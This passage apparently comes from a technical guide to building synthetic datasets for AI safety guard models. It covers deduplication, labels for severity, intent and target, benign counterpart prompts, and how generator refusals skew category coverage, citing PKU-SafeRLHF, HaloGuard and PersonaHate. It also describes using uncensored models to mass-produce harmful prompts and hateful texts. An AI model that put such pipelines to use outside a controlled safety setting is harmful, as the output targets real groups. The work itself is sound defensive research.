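After generation, Rao and colleagues removed prompts that shared too many 3-grams, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. Similarity is usually measured as the number of 3-grams that two prompts share, divided by the number of distinct 3-grams across both. Comparing every pair in a large dataset is slow, so they estimated similarity with MinHash, which assigns a random number to every 3-gram and keeps the smallest number for each prompt. The chance that two prompts have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so repeating the process with many sets of random numbers gives a good estimate. The stored numbers can also be used to find likely matches without checking every pair.

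The threshold is less strict than it sounds, at least for short prompts. If two prompts of n words differ in one word near the middle, and the 3-grams are runs of three words that don't repeat, three of the n − 2 runs change. The overlap is then

(n − 5) / (n + 1)

If two 20-word prompts differ by one word near the middle, the Jaccard similarity of their 3-grams is 0.71, so the filter removes one of them. For ten-word prompts, the similarity is only 0.45, and both stay in the dataset. Two prompts that express the same idea in completely different words share no 3-grams, so the filter always keeps both.

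Filtering by embedding similarity would catch more paraphrases, but it can also remove different ideas. At a threshold of 0.8, it would match 20% to 32% of the pairs that express different ideas in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis. That rate may differ between short prompts about fraud and answers to open-ended questions, so a developer should read a sample of the matched pairs before choosing a threshold.

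No filter can add an idea the generator never wrote. Suppose a filter reduces the 70 phishing prompts to 20 and the 20 charity prompts to 15, and keeps all 10 romance scams. The effective number of ideas rises from 2.2 to 2.9 because the three groups are closer in size. Filtering can't raise it above 3, the number of groups, and insurance fraud is still missing. The category is also 55 prompts short of its quota.

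### Filling the gaps

If the developer requests 55 replacements with the original instruction, about 39 of them will be phishing prompts again. It is better to find out which kinds of prompts are missing and request those. The developer can find these gaps by sorting the existing prompts into a finer taxonomy, as described earlier, or into a list of ideas from real conversations, and can then write a separate instruction for each gap. Clustering the existing prompts won't reveal the gaps, because a clustering algorithm can only group the prompts it is given.

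In the fraud example, the developer might identify five missing kinds of fraud and ask the generator for 11 prompts on each. If it writes them as asked, the category again has 100 prompts, and the effective number of ideas rises from 2.9 to 7.8, close to the maximum of 8. Once a leaf covers a single idea, this method can add little more variety, so the rest has to come from other features of the request, such as its severity or the user's intent.

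## Adding severity, intent and target to the topic

Requests in the same leaf category can differ widely. Under "breaking into accounts", one user might want to lock a friend out of a game for an evening, another to take over the system that runs a hospital, and a third to get back into her own email after losing her phone. If the developer stores only the leaf with each prompt, the labels don't show how many of each kind the dataset contains, and the generator determines the mix.

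These requests also differ in severity, intent and target. Severity is how much harm would follow if the user got what they asked for. Intent is what the user means to do with the answer, as far as the prompt shows. Target is who would be hurt. The generator's instruction can specify a value for each alongside the leaf topic.

| Axis | Value | Request about breaking into accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Minor | Locking a friend out of a game for an evening |
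| Severity | Moderate | Emptying someone's savings account |
| Severity | Severe | Shutting down the computers of many hospitals |
| Intent | Benign | Asking how banks notice stolen logins |
| Intent | Dual-use | Asking how to regain access to an account, without saying whose |
| Intent | Malicious | Asking how to read a former partner's messages |
| Target | The user | A scam victim asking how to switch off her own account's security |
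| Target | A named person | Getting into one particular colleague's email |
| Target | A group | Getting into the accounts of a mosque's members |
| Target | The public | Taking over a city's transport system |

### Severity as a level for each prompt

The Peking University group that built BeaverTails put severity into the generator's instructions for a later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The dataset has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Models wrote about 78% of the prompts.

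The researchers first wrote many example prompts by hand and kept 30 for each category, spread over the three levels. They also wrote safety guidelines for every category, and each generated prompt had to violate at least one of them. Each call to the generator covered one category and included definitions of the levels, three example prompts and the guidelines. The researchers instructed the model to plan first, state which guidelines its questions would violate, and then write three questions in order of increasing harm.

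Asking for all three questions at once is sensible because the generator doesn't need an exact definition of "moderate". It only has to make the second question worse than the first and milder than the third. Each successful call also adds one prompt per level, so the quotas stay equal without any counting. The randomness setting was low, so much of the variety had to come from changing the examples. If the 30 examples were split evenly and each call used one from each level, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sets.

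The levels combine the size of the harm with the response it would require. Ji and colleagues drew on film, television and video-game ratings, US emergency management, and Anthropic's policy for handling the risks of more capable models.

| Level | Impact | Response required | Example under drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, within the law | Simple steps by the people affected | Having a very small amount for personal use |
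| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, up to death, and possibly a crime | Government or professional help | Small-scale dealing |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as mass casualties or large economic losses | National or international resources | An international smuggling network |

Severity here depends partly on the target, because only harm to a group can be rated severe. A single murder is therefore rated moderate, while large-scale market manipulation is rated severe. A developer who set larger quotas for more severe harms would end up with more prompts about market manipulation than about murder.

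The definitions in the generator's instruction also differ slightly from those in the table. They associate moderate harm with moderate injury or property loss, and severe harm with large numbers of casualties. A single death fits neither description well, so the generator had no clear rule for classifying it.

After the models answered the prompts, annotators assigned a severity level to each unsafe question-answer pair. A question about bribery that is answered with advice to see a lawyer has no severity label, because the pair counts as safe. The labels therefore don't show whether the generator followed its severity instruction.

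Ji and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier that predicts both whether a pair is safe and how severe the harm is. An application could then perhaps show a warning for minor harm and block severe harm. The classifier's accuracy on severity was 85%, but it found only 47% of the minor cases, against 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. Almost half of the pairs it labelled minor belonged in another category.

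Only about 3% of the test pairs seem to have been labelled minor, based on the reported error rates. Yet the generator was told to write as many minor prompts as severe ones. Perhaps many of the minor prompts drew harmless answers, or the generator made them more severe than requested.

### Severity as a tier for a whole policy

*HaloGuard 1.0* assigns severity to whole policies instead. Each policy has one of four risk tiers, and the tier determines how many kinds of request on the topic count as harmless and should still get through.

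Policies in the critical tier, such as those on chemical weapons and child sexual abuse material, have narrow boundaries. Policies in the high-risk tier, including those on violence, hacking and firearms, have wider ones. The moderate tier covers topics with many legitimate uses, such as drugs and fraud. The last tier, "sensitive", includes self-harm support and hate speech, where context matters a great deal and false alarms are a particular danger.

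The sensitive tier reflects how hard it is to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It doesn't really belong at the bottom of a severity scale, since suicide is hardly less serious than fraud. The four tiers therefore mix severity with the difficulty of telling requests apart, though both are relevant to how many benign prompts a policy needs.

A separate setting controls whether the benign prompts include figures of speech. It is on for violence, because people use phrases like "killing it in the market", and off for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

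The tier affects only the mix of data and the decision thresholds, and the guard never outputs it. After training, the developers set a separate threshold for each label, so the guard can flag doubtful prompts more readily in a high-risk category than in one with many legitimate uses.

Assigning a tier to each policy takes much less work than assigning a level to every prompt, because the harmful policies require only 29 decisions. But a tier, like a severity weight for a whole category, doesn't distinguish mild requests from grave ones. The two methods work well together, because the tier can set the number of benign prompts for a policy and the levels can spread its harmful prompts from mild to grave.

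### What the prompt reveals about intent

The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) sorts prompts into three kinds. Benign prompts are clearly not harmful, malicious prompts state or strongly imply a harmful purpose, and dual-use prompts have an unclear purpose. For example, a dual-use prompt might ask for ways to recover access to an account when the same methods would work on another person's account.

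These values describe the evidence in the prompt, not the user's character. A dual-use prompt may come from an honest person or a thief. To generate one, a developer should probably instruct the model to leave out the user's purpose, since a model told to write about "a user with unclear intent" may well add a suspicious hint that makes the intent clear.

Yuan and colleagues used the three kinds to break down test results on prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model classified about 9,000 of these prompts from their text alone. The researchers caution that intent is fairly subjective and that their classifier tended to label some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. For instance, a request to exploit a software bug could be an attack or a homework exercise.

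Adding motives to generated prompts does not necessarily vary their intent. In a second step of the PKU-SafeRLHF pipeline, Ji and colleagues had a model guess why the user had asked a question and add that reason in the user's voice. For example, the model added a complaint about treatment costs to a question about secretly dumping factory wastewater. Prompts averaged 28.1 tokens (words or parts of words), up from 18.5 in BeaverTails. But the step's published examples all keep the harmful purpose, so it made the malicious prompts more varied but added no new kinds of intent.

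A comparison by Yuan and colleagues provides a good argument against relying too heavily on stated intent. Two prompts requested the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but one was worded a little more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. If training prompts differ only in their stated purpose, the model learns to rely on a statement it can't check.

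OpenAI's alternative is to judge the response. For a dual-use request, the model may give general information and withhold the operational details. Intent still matters, because the model should refuse a user who clearly wants to hurt someone, even if it would give anyone else the same general information. A developer therefore needs prompts that vary the intent and prompts that vary the amount of detail, preferably on the same topic.

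Benchmark designers often describe the user instead of the intent. For MLCommons v0.5, Vidgen and colleagues specified typical, malicious and vulnerable users, and the assessment standard that Ghosh and colleagues describe for AILuminate v1.0 also sets out personas for its prompts. A persona probably gives a generator more information than the word "malicious", because it suggests how the person writes and what they already know. However, "vulnerable" describes the user's risk rather than their intent. A person in crisis who asks about overdoses may wish nobody else any harm but be in danger themselves.

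### Benign counterparts

*HaloGuard 1.0* varies intent by pairing every harmful subcategory with a benign counterpart. The generator uses the taxonomy's lists of shared words and of harmless topics easily confused with harmful ones.

The benign half takes one of nine angles: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. For stolen passwords, a legal counterpart might be about the penalty for logging into someone else's account, and an etymological one might be about the origin of the word "phishing". The build stops if any harmful subcategory lacks a benign counterpart. The source pool contains 155,769 of these counterparts.

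The purpose of the pairs is to make individual words useless as evidence. If h harmful prompts and b benign prompts contain a word, then among prompts with that word

P(unsafe | word) = h / (h + b)

Suppose a developer asks for 100 harmful prompts about violence and 100 harmless ones. Of the harmful prompts, 40 mention accelerants, the substances that arsonists use to spread a fire. The harmless prompts cover battles, boxing matches and figures of speech, so perhaps only 10 mention accelerants. Of the 50 prompts that contain the word, 80% are then harmful, and a guard model can do well by memorising it. If the developer narrows the category to the use of accelerants, the harmless prompts have to mention them too. With 40 mentions in each set, only 50% of the prompts containing the word are harmful, so the guard model has to use the rest of the prompt.

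This is why the pairs depend on narrow leaf categories. If a category is broad, the generator can change the topic along with the purpose, and the guard model can learn to tell the prompts apart by topic.

The paired prompts differ in the kind of information they request as well as in intent, although the developers describe intent as the only difference. This is because each benign specification ends with a ban on operational details. A guard trained on these pairs could learn to separate requests for instructions from requests for general information. That may be an advantage, since the o3 example shows that a distinction based on purpose alone can be fragile. But the benign prompts in these pairs leave out innocent practical questions, such as those of the woman locked out of her own email. Other harmless prompts in the corpus cover some practical needs, including authorised security testing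 and support for people who self-harm.

Developers also need to take care when dividing pairs between the training and test sets. If the harmful half is in the training set and its counterpart is in the test set, a good score may only mean that the guard recognises the topic. *HaloGuard 1.0* keeps both halves in the same set, along with their translations and reworked versions.

### Who would be hurt

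None of the schemes compared earlier makes target a separate axis, although other developers may well do so. The category usually implies the target. In AILuminate, suicide and self-harm concerns the user, hate concerns groups, and indiscriminate weapons endanger the public. PKU-SafeRLHF builds the target into its severity levels. The GUISE taxonomy names particular ethnic groups only in its hate leaves.

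Categories such as fraud, privacy and violent crime don't specify a target. The generator will probably write mostly about an unspecified "someone" unless the instruction asks for a sister, a company's pensioners or everybody in a town. The target matters considerably for privacy prompts, because finding one woman's address suggests stalking, compiling a list of a religious group's members suggests persecution, and leaking a million health records is a different crime from either.

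The right response can also depend on the target. When the user is the one at risk, a refusal alone may do harm, because the user needs support. A developer who plans to write responses to the prompts should therefore store the target, even if the guard never uses it.

Changing the target of a harm sometimes changes its category. The MLCommons rules put violence against oneself under suicide and self-harm, so a generator given the category "violent crimes" and the target "the user" cannot follow both instructions.

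A generator asked to name a victim may pick a celebrity or politician, which could teach a guard model to associate those names with harm. Invented names avoid this, as long as the same names also appear in benign prompts.

### The arithmetic of crossing the axes

With 14 categories, the number in BeaverTails, three severity levels, three intents and four targets give

14 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 504 cells

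Each topic now has 36 versions, which is manageable for a short list of categories but not for a fine-grained taxonomy. The table divides the earlier budget of 30,000 requests evenly among the cells, before any refusals or filtering.

| Topics | Cells | Requests per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 14 categories | 504 | 60 |
| 279 leaves | 10,044 | 3 |
| 2,416 subcategories | 86,976 | 0.3 |

*HaloGuard 1.0* instead crosses each subcategory with three axes that describe the form of the request. These are the type of interaction (a direct request, role-play or a hypothetical), the depth (an overview, steps or technical detail) and the content format (prose, a list, or questions and answers). With three options per axis, each subcategory has 27 cells. A figure caption mentions seven axes, but the text defines only these three.

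With about 1,280 harmful subcategories, as estimated earlier, a full grid would have roughly 35,000 harmful cells. The corpus contains about 213,000 harmful records in English, an average of around six per cell, and many of these records are reworked versions of others.

Harmless subcategories have much smaller grids. The published example about violent business idioms allows only direct requests for overviews, in two content forms, so it has two cells. If the whole pilot policy on violence followed the published examples, its 17 harmful subcategories would have 459 cells and its 15 harmless ones would have 30.

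This saves money, but it could make the form of a request a clue to its label. If role-play is common among harmful prompts and rare among harmless ones, a guard may start to flag role-play itself. The developers address this risk elsewhere in the pipeline by applying disguises such as role-play to both halves of a pair and including innocent role-play in one family of everyday benign prompts. Giving harmless subcategories the same range of forms as harmful ones would be safer, even with fewer prompts in each.

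Crossing can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. Vidgen and colleagues created 43,090 test prompts for seven hazard categories by inserting sentence fragments into templates for different types of interaction. That is an average of more than 6,000 prompts per category, but a template that accepts 50 fragments produces 50 prompts with the same structure.

### Cells that can't exist

Many of the 504 cells make no sense. A benign request has no harm to grade and no victim, so its severity and target are undefined. With a single benign cell per category, the total falls to

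14 × (2 × 3 × 4 + 1) = 350

If only harm to a group can be severe, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, the user and a named person also can't be targets at the severe level. That leaves 10 of the 12 combinations of severity and target, and the total becomes 14 × (2 × 10 + 1) = 294.

A developer who pairs harmful prompts with benign counterparts may prefer to keep the larger grid and give each benign prompt the severity and target labels of its harmful counterpart. These labels describe the harm that the benign prompt resembles, so the developer can check whether the guard refuses benign prompts more often when they resemble the most severe harms.

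Other gaps depend on the topic. Ji and colleagues wrote examples for 55 of the 57 combinations of their 19 categories and three severity levels. They could not give a severe case of copyright infringement or a minor case of human trafficking. However, their published instruction asks for three questions of increasing harm for every category. A generator asked for a severe copyright violation will probably exaggerate a mild one or switch to another category, perhaps the theft of state secrets.

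Marking impossible cells before generation is therefore worthwhile. Reviewing all 10,044 cells by hand is impractical, but a developer can list the valid combinations for each of the 14 categories and let the leaves inherit them.

Rare combinations of labels, however, may deserve extra prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' ChatGPT sample, most dual-use prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so collected data probably contain few dual-use prompts about hate. A generator can supply them. An ambiguous joke about a religious group, for example, is harder for a guard model to classify than an open insult.

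### Covering every pair of values

A developer who can't fill the full grid can choose a smaller set of cells that still includes every pair of values from different axes. Software testers use such designs because many faults depend on only one or two settings. HaloGuard's three form axes would need only nine cells instead of 27.

| | Overview | Steps | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Prose | List | Questions and answers |
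| Role-play | List | Questions and answers | Prose |
| Hypothetical | Questions and answers | Prose | List |

Each content form appears once in every row and every column, so every pair of values is covered. In general, such a design needs at least as many cells as the product of its two longest axes. For the 504-cell grid, that minimum is 14 × 4 = 56, and 56 cells are enough. With 279 leaves, the number of cells falls from 10,044 to 1,116, so the same total number of requests allows about 27 per cell instead of three.

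The smaller design drops most combinations of three values. Each category keeps only four of its 36 versions, so the weapons category may lack a malicious and severe request aimed at the public. The developer should add the most dangerous combinations by hand. With only 14 categories, there is little reason to use this design, because 30,000 requests would put more than 500 in each of the 56 cells and the generator would soon start repeating itself.

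Drawing the values at random for every request is even simpler and adds only a few lines to the script that calls the generator. With 30,000 draws over 10,044 cells, about 500 cells (5%) would stay empty, which is a small loss.

### Disagreement about severity

Annotators can disagree about severity even when they follow the same guide. In one worked example, the PKU-SafeRLHF annotation guide classifies a plan to beat a schoolmate with an iron rod as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening. But the guide's definitions of severity levels limit minor harm to slight discomfort and lawful acts, so an annotator who relied on them would choose moderate harm.

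Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 88% between GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality checkers, managers and researchers, but they don't give a separate figure for severity. Annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels before deciding, which probably raised their agreement with it.

Different scales can produce even larger disagreements. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade responses on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines the worst possible harm with its likelihood. A vague answer about nuclear weapons could rate as negligible because it is very unlikely to help anyone build one, while a judge who considered only the size of the possible harm would call it severe. A developer who merges data from two sources should check whether both scales include likelihood.

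If a judge chooses the right value 85% of the time on each of severity, intent and target, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right for 0.85³, or about 61%, of the prompts. Counts for individual cells are therefore much less reliable than counts for a single axis. For severity, it may be better to show the judge the three prompts from one call in random order and ask it to rank them, since the generator had to make the same distinction.

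### Which benefits experiments have isolated

None of the main experiments in these papers is an ablation that removes severity, intent or target from the generated prompts and keeps everything else the same.

In direct comparisons, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on BeaverTails 81% to 90% of the time for helpfulness and 87% to 92% for harmlessness. But the datasets differ in their prompts, answers, categories and annotation, so these results don't show that the severity levels caused the improvement. Ji and colleagues also plotted embeddings of the prompts and found a wider spread than in BeaverTails, but the handwritten examples and added background could explain that just as well as the severity levels.

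*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no results for a guard trained without the pairs, the tiers or the form axes. The pairs have some support from earlier research on other tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, where the technique originated. Researchers edited documents just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the edited ones, and vice versa. This makes it plausible that a guard trained without pairs would rely on keywords, but it doesn't show how much the pairs help.

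Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety-training method. The new method made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on benign and malicious prompts about the same. The experiment did not test whether varying intent in the training prompts helps. It does show that intent labels are useful in a test set, since a single average would have hidden that the improvement was on dual-use prompts.

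Benign counterparts would be the easiest component to test. A developer could train one guard on harmful prompts and their benign counterparts, and another on the same harmful prompts and unpaired benign prompts from the same broad categories. Both training sets would need the same number of benign prompts, because adding benign prompts of almost any kind is likely to reduce false alarms.

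## What the generator declines to write

A harm category can be well defined and still have no prompts because the generator refuses to write them. Most capable chat models learn to refuse harmful requests before release, and some also refuse to write examples of such requests. If a developer uses one of these as the generator, the dataset will contain few prompts on the topics the model avoids, whatever the quota.

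Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for an IBM pipeline in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*. They argue that simply asking a model for unsafe examples produces output that reflects the model's own alignment instead of the policy the developer wants to teach. This matters because the topics a generator avoids most are probably among the most serious.

A model can reasonably write a harmful request that it would refuse to answer, because the request usually contains much less dangerous information than the answer. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to fill fixed category quotas. The harmful ones were direct requests of 12 to 14 words on subjects such as malware, financial fraud and weapons. Short requests are the easy case, because a long prompt full of technical detail, or one that insults somebody, already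 does some of the harm itself.

### How refusals appear in the data

Suppose the leaf is "stalking a former partner" and the instruction asks for a severe request. The generator can fail in several ways.

| What happens | Example | Effect on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The generator apologises and writes no prompt | The leaf is one prompt short |
| Milder prompt | A question about reading an ex's public posts | The count is right, but the severity is too low |
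| Change of topic | A question about blocking an ex's phone number | The count is right, but the prompt belongs elsewhere |
| Stored refusal | The pipeline saves the apology as if a user had written it | The count is right, but the record isn't a request |

Only open refusals leave the dataset with fewer prompts than requested. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which analyses refusals in training data, also includes "soft" refusals, which gently decline and offer an alternative without saying no. In a generation pipeline, the alternative could be a milder prompt or a different topic, and a script that only counts prompts would accept either.

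A generator that doesn't know enough about a topic can produce the same result. Baracaldo and colleagues found that open models had trouble writing malicious prompts for some risks, which they attribute to a lack of knowledge. An earlier version of their pipeline filled these gaps with safe prompts and gave no warning. The newer version uses Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, to check every prompt against the written policy, so the developer notices the problem sooner.

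### How refusals change the shares

Let q(c) be the planned share of requests for category c, and r(c) the share of those requests that the generator refuses. If nothing else removes prompts, the category's share of the finished data is

share(c) = q(c)(1 − r(c)) / Σ_k q(k)(1 − r(k))

where the sum runs over all the categories k. The factor 1 − r(c) is the part of the earlier survival term, a, that depends on refusals, averaged over the category.

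Suppose a developer requests 1,000 prompts in each of two categories, and the generator refuses 5% of the requests in one and 60% in the other. That leaves 950 and 400 prompts, so the even split becomes about 70% and 30%. If the generator refused 60% in both, the split would stay even and only the total would fall. The balance between categories therefore depends on how much the refusal rates differ, and the same is true of subcategories or severity levels within a category.

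### Why refilling the quota can select the mildest prompts

The developer could keep sending requests until each category has 1,000 prompts. On average, this takes about 1,053 requests for the first category (1,000/0.95) and 2,500 for the second (1,000/0.4). IBM's pipeline loops in this way until it has the number of samples the developer asked for.

But the 60% may be an average of very different rates. In this invented example, the generator refuses 30% of the mild requests in the second category and 90% of the severe ones.

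| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Planned prompts | 500 | 500 |
| Refusal rate | 30% | 90% |
| Prompts from 1,000 requests | 350 | 50 |
| Prompts from 2,500 requests | 875 | 125 |

The category now has its 1,000 prompts, but seven out of eight are mild. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. An income survey has the same problem if rich people are less willing to answer. Calling more people makes the sample bigger, but rich people are still underrepresented.

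Separate quotas for each severity level reduce the bias. At these refusal rates, 500 severe prompts would take about 5,000 requests and 500 mild ones about 714. The generator may still accept the mildest severe requests more often than the rest, so some of the bias remains within that level. The quota can't be filled if the generator refuses every request.

It isn't clear how much this matters for a guard model. A guard that flags mild requests may well flag blunter ones too, because they are more obvious. But some serious topics have their own technical vocabulary, which the guard is less likely to recognise if the training prompts never use it.

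### What the hate-speech figures show

Some of the most detailed published figures concern hate speech. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent eight models the same 155,380 instructions for short texts about 34 identity groups. Half asked for positive views of a group and half for negative views. Llama-3.1-8B produced a usable text for 99.2% of the instructions, and Claude-3-Haiku for 12.3%.

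The texts from Claude-3-Haiku were also less often hateful. Six judges (four language models and two moderation tools) voted on each text, which counted as hateful if at least four judged it so. Of the usable texts, 18.7% of Llama's were hateful, compared with 4.3% of Claude's. Per 1,000 instructions, Llama produced about 186 hateful texts and Claude about 5. Llama therefore produced eight times as many usable texts but about 35 times as many hateful ones.

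Part of this difference may come from selection, because a strict model can refuse most requests for negative views and accept requests for friendly ones. The rest may come from the model softening the negative views it agrees to write, but the published totals aren't enough to separate the two effects.

A generator can also accept most requests without writing the requested material. GPT-4o-mini produced usable texts for 70.5% of the instructions, so it must have answered at least 41% of the requests for negative views, even if it answered every request for positive ones. Yet the judges found only 3.6% of its texts hateful. A text can express a negative view without being hateful, so the non-hateful texts aren't all failures. The hate rate is also uncertain, because a separate comparison in the paper gives 7% and 21% for two sets of GPT-4o-mini's texts.

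Refusal rates also depend on the instruction. In a smaller test with 3,400 plain requests per model, three commercial models refused between 96% and 100% of them. A developer should therefore measure r with the instruction the pipeline will use. These figures come from older models and may not apply to current ones. They also concern hateful texts, which are harmful in themselves, so a pipeline that generates user requests might get fewer refusals.

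All 34 identity groups had equal quotas, but refusals left the largest group with 1.3 times as many texts as the smallest. The hateful share varied much more, from 3.5% of the texts about atheists to 27.0% of those about Jews. Softening, the generators' training data or the judges could contribute to this difference.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by generating far more texts than they needed. They drew up to 1,000 hateful texts per group from a pool of 791,283 texts and ended up with 33,726, which is 274 short of the maximum. Generating the pool cost about $120 in fees for the commercial models and took 40 hours on graphics processors for the open ones. Overproduction is therefore practical at this scale. Selecting by the judges' label is better than refilling by count alone, but it doesn't show whether the hateful texts cover the full range of severity.

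### Refusal rates by category are rare

Published figures on how often generators refuse to write data in each harm category are hard to find. The papers on HaloGuard, AprielGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF and IBM's pipeline don't appear to give any.

Many papers report only the final counts. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), for example, used GPT-4 and Gemini to write requests that models would probably refuse, and its final dataset had 100 in each of five categories. Those equal counts could have come from 500 successful attempts or from several thousand attempts with many refusals.

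*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that refusal rates for translating harmful prompts were typically 5% to 20% per language, and higher in languages with little training data. If a translator receives 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign counterparts and refuses 20% of the harmful ones, 80 harmful and 100 benign prompts remain. Only 44% of the prompts in that language are then harmful, so the language becomes a weak clue that a prompt is safe.

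Benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench report how often models refuse to answer requests in each harm category. These rates are a poor substitute for the rate at which a generator declines to write such requests, because a model may be willing to write a request that it would refuse to answer.

When a finished dataset has few examples in a category, that is only indirect evidence that the generator refused to write them. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025), which presents a safety dataset from NVIDIA, analysed the topics in WildGuard's data and found poor coverage of child sexual abuse and of suicide and self-harm. GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training set, so refusals are a plausible cause. But the quotas or the choice of topics could have had the same effect, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

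### Finding refusals that look like data

The Swahili refusal that ended up in HaloGuard's corpus was labeled harmless, which limits the damage because that label is correct for an apology. If the same text had been labeled unsafe, it could have trained the guard to flag polite apologies in Swahili.

The developers then added a detector that compares meanings instead of looking for English keywords. It uses BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model, to compare each candidate text with 16 standard refusal phrases, some of them in languages other than English. If the highest cosine similarity exceeds 0.72, the pipeline discards the text.

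In the developers' tests, refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and real content between 0.40 and 0.61. The threshold is near the middle of the gap, which leaves some margin for error in languages they haven't tested. If the embedding model is unavailable, the pipeline uses keywords instead.

Zhang and colleagues also found that keyword matching missed some refusals, so they added a second check for subtler ones, such as disclaimers and abstract discussions of hate speech. It flagged another 8.6% of outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. The paper gives the same total of 791,283 texts before and after this check, so it is unclear whether these refusals are still in the corpus.

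In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited social media posts and sometimes refused because the posts were hateful. The researchers found that a judge model detected these refusals better than keywords did. The judge had to decide whether the text could itself be a social media post. If so, the text didn't count as a refusal, even if it moralised. A similar test would work for synthetic prompts, with the judge deciding whether a user could have typed the text.

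Another option is to train a small classifier to detect refusals. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which presents a multilingual dataset for rewriting toxic text, trained one on normal responses and refusals that Gemini and Llama models wrote to real users' messages. A small classifier should need less compute than a large judge model, but its training examples have to include the kinds of refusal the generator produces.

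None of these methods is designed to catch a softened prompt, because a mild question does not look like a refusal. HaloGuard therefore uses a second model to compare each translated harmful prompt with its English source and reject translations that tone down the request, hide the user's intent or reduce the prompt to a summary.

This check failed in an Amharic pilot, where the model rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that a manual review and the refusal detector had found accurate. The developers turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so softened prompts in these languages are more likely to get through. The check also needs a source text for comparison. When a generator writes a new prompt, the judge can compare it only with the instruction, which is one reason to state the requested severity in the instruction.

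### Generators without refusal training

A developer can avoid many refusals by choosing a generator that was never trained to refuse. PKU-SafeRLHF used two such models, Alpaca3-70B for 63.6% of its prompts and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored for 14.0%. Ji and colleagues made Alpaca3-70B by fine-tuning a Llama 3 base model on general instructions, without a separate round of safety training. They don't say they chose it to avoid refusals. The reasons they give for not using ordinary chat models, including transparency and computing costs, concern the responses.

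*AprielGuard* used Mixtral-8x7B and in-house uncensored models to generate unsafe content. It still needed a judge and keyword checks to remove refusals and safe outputs, so such generators don't remove the need for filtering. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were removed.

A generator that doesn't refuse may still produce a narrow range of text. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen altered so that they wouldn't refuse to write toxic text. The models repeated a small set of insults. Detoxification models, which rewrite toxic text politely, performed up to 30% worse when trained on this output than when trained on human-written data. Detoxification is a different task from safety fine-tuning, but repetitive harmful prompts would probably be a problem there too.

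Using different generators for safe and unsafe prompts also risks teaching a guard to predict the label from the generators' writing habits, such as sentence length. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses "censored" models for safe queries and "uncensored" ones for unsafe queries. It is safer to have each generator write both kinds of prompt, as HaloGuard does.

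A model that writes any harmful prompt will probably also answer many such prompts, so the developer has to restrict access to it. Many models' licence terms forbid using their output to train other models, which further limits the developer's choice of generator.

Strict generators can still add useful variety to a mix. Claude-3-Haiku supplied only 2.4% of the texts in PersonaHate, but its texts were the closest match for 5.8% of the regions in the combined embedding space. Some of the variety it added may have come from positive texts.

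If the dataset also includes responses, a generator that rarely refuses creates the opposite problem, a shortage of refusals. For AEGIS2.0, Mistral-7B complied with so many harmful requests that Ghosh and colleagues had another model, Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 refusals.

### People, omissions and refusal logs

For the most serious categories, a developer can pay specialists to write the prompts. This is too expensive for a whole taxonomy but may be affordable for a few subcategories. Specialists know which requests are realistic, and they can follow the developer's policy instead of a generator's. But the work can be distressing, and a handful of writers will produce a limited range of styles.

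Reusing existing prompts takes less work than generating new ones, and Ghosh and colleagues took theirs from four earlier collections. But such collections can have the same gaps as generated prompts. Baracaldo and colleagues mention a public dataset with fewer than ten child-safety samples, which is too few to train a model.

Sometimes it is better not to generate prompts for a harm category at all. In some countries, even fictional text that sexualises children is illegal, and detailed prompts about weapons could contain information that the developer doesn't want to store. Published accounts of these pipelines contain little about such decisions. In one of IBM's trials, the person with final authority rejected some policies, but only because the risks didn't seem to need mitigation in the intended setting.

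If the developer generates no prompts for a category, the guard has to rely on what it learns from neighbouring categories. The developer should still list the category in the taxonomy and mark it "not generated" to show that the gap is deliberate. A specialist organisation may be able to test the finished guard on material that the developer can't hold.

Refusal logs would make these gaps easier to see. For each leaf category and severity level, a developer can record the generator, the number of requests, the explicit refusals, the prompts rejected as too mild, and the prompts kept.

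A small pilot can provide initial estimates of refusal rates before the full run. With 100 requests per category and a true refusal rate of 60%, the estimate will usually be within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a category with 5% refusals from one with 60%, and 12 categories need only 1,200 requests.

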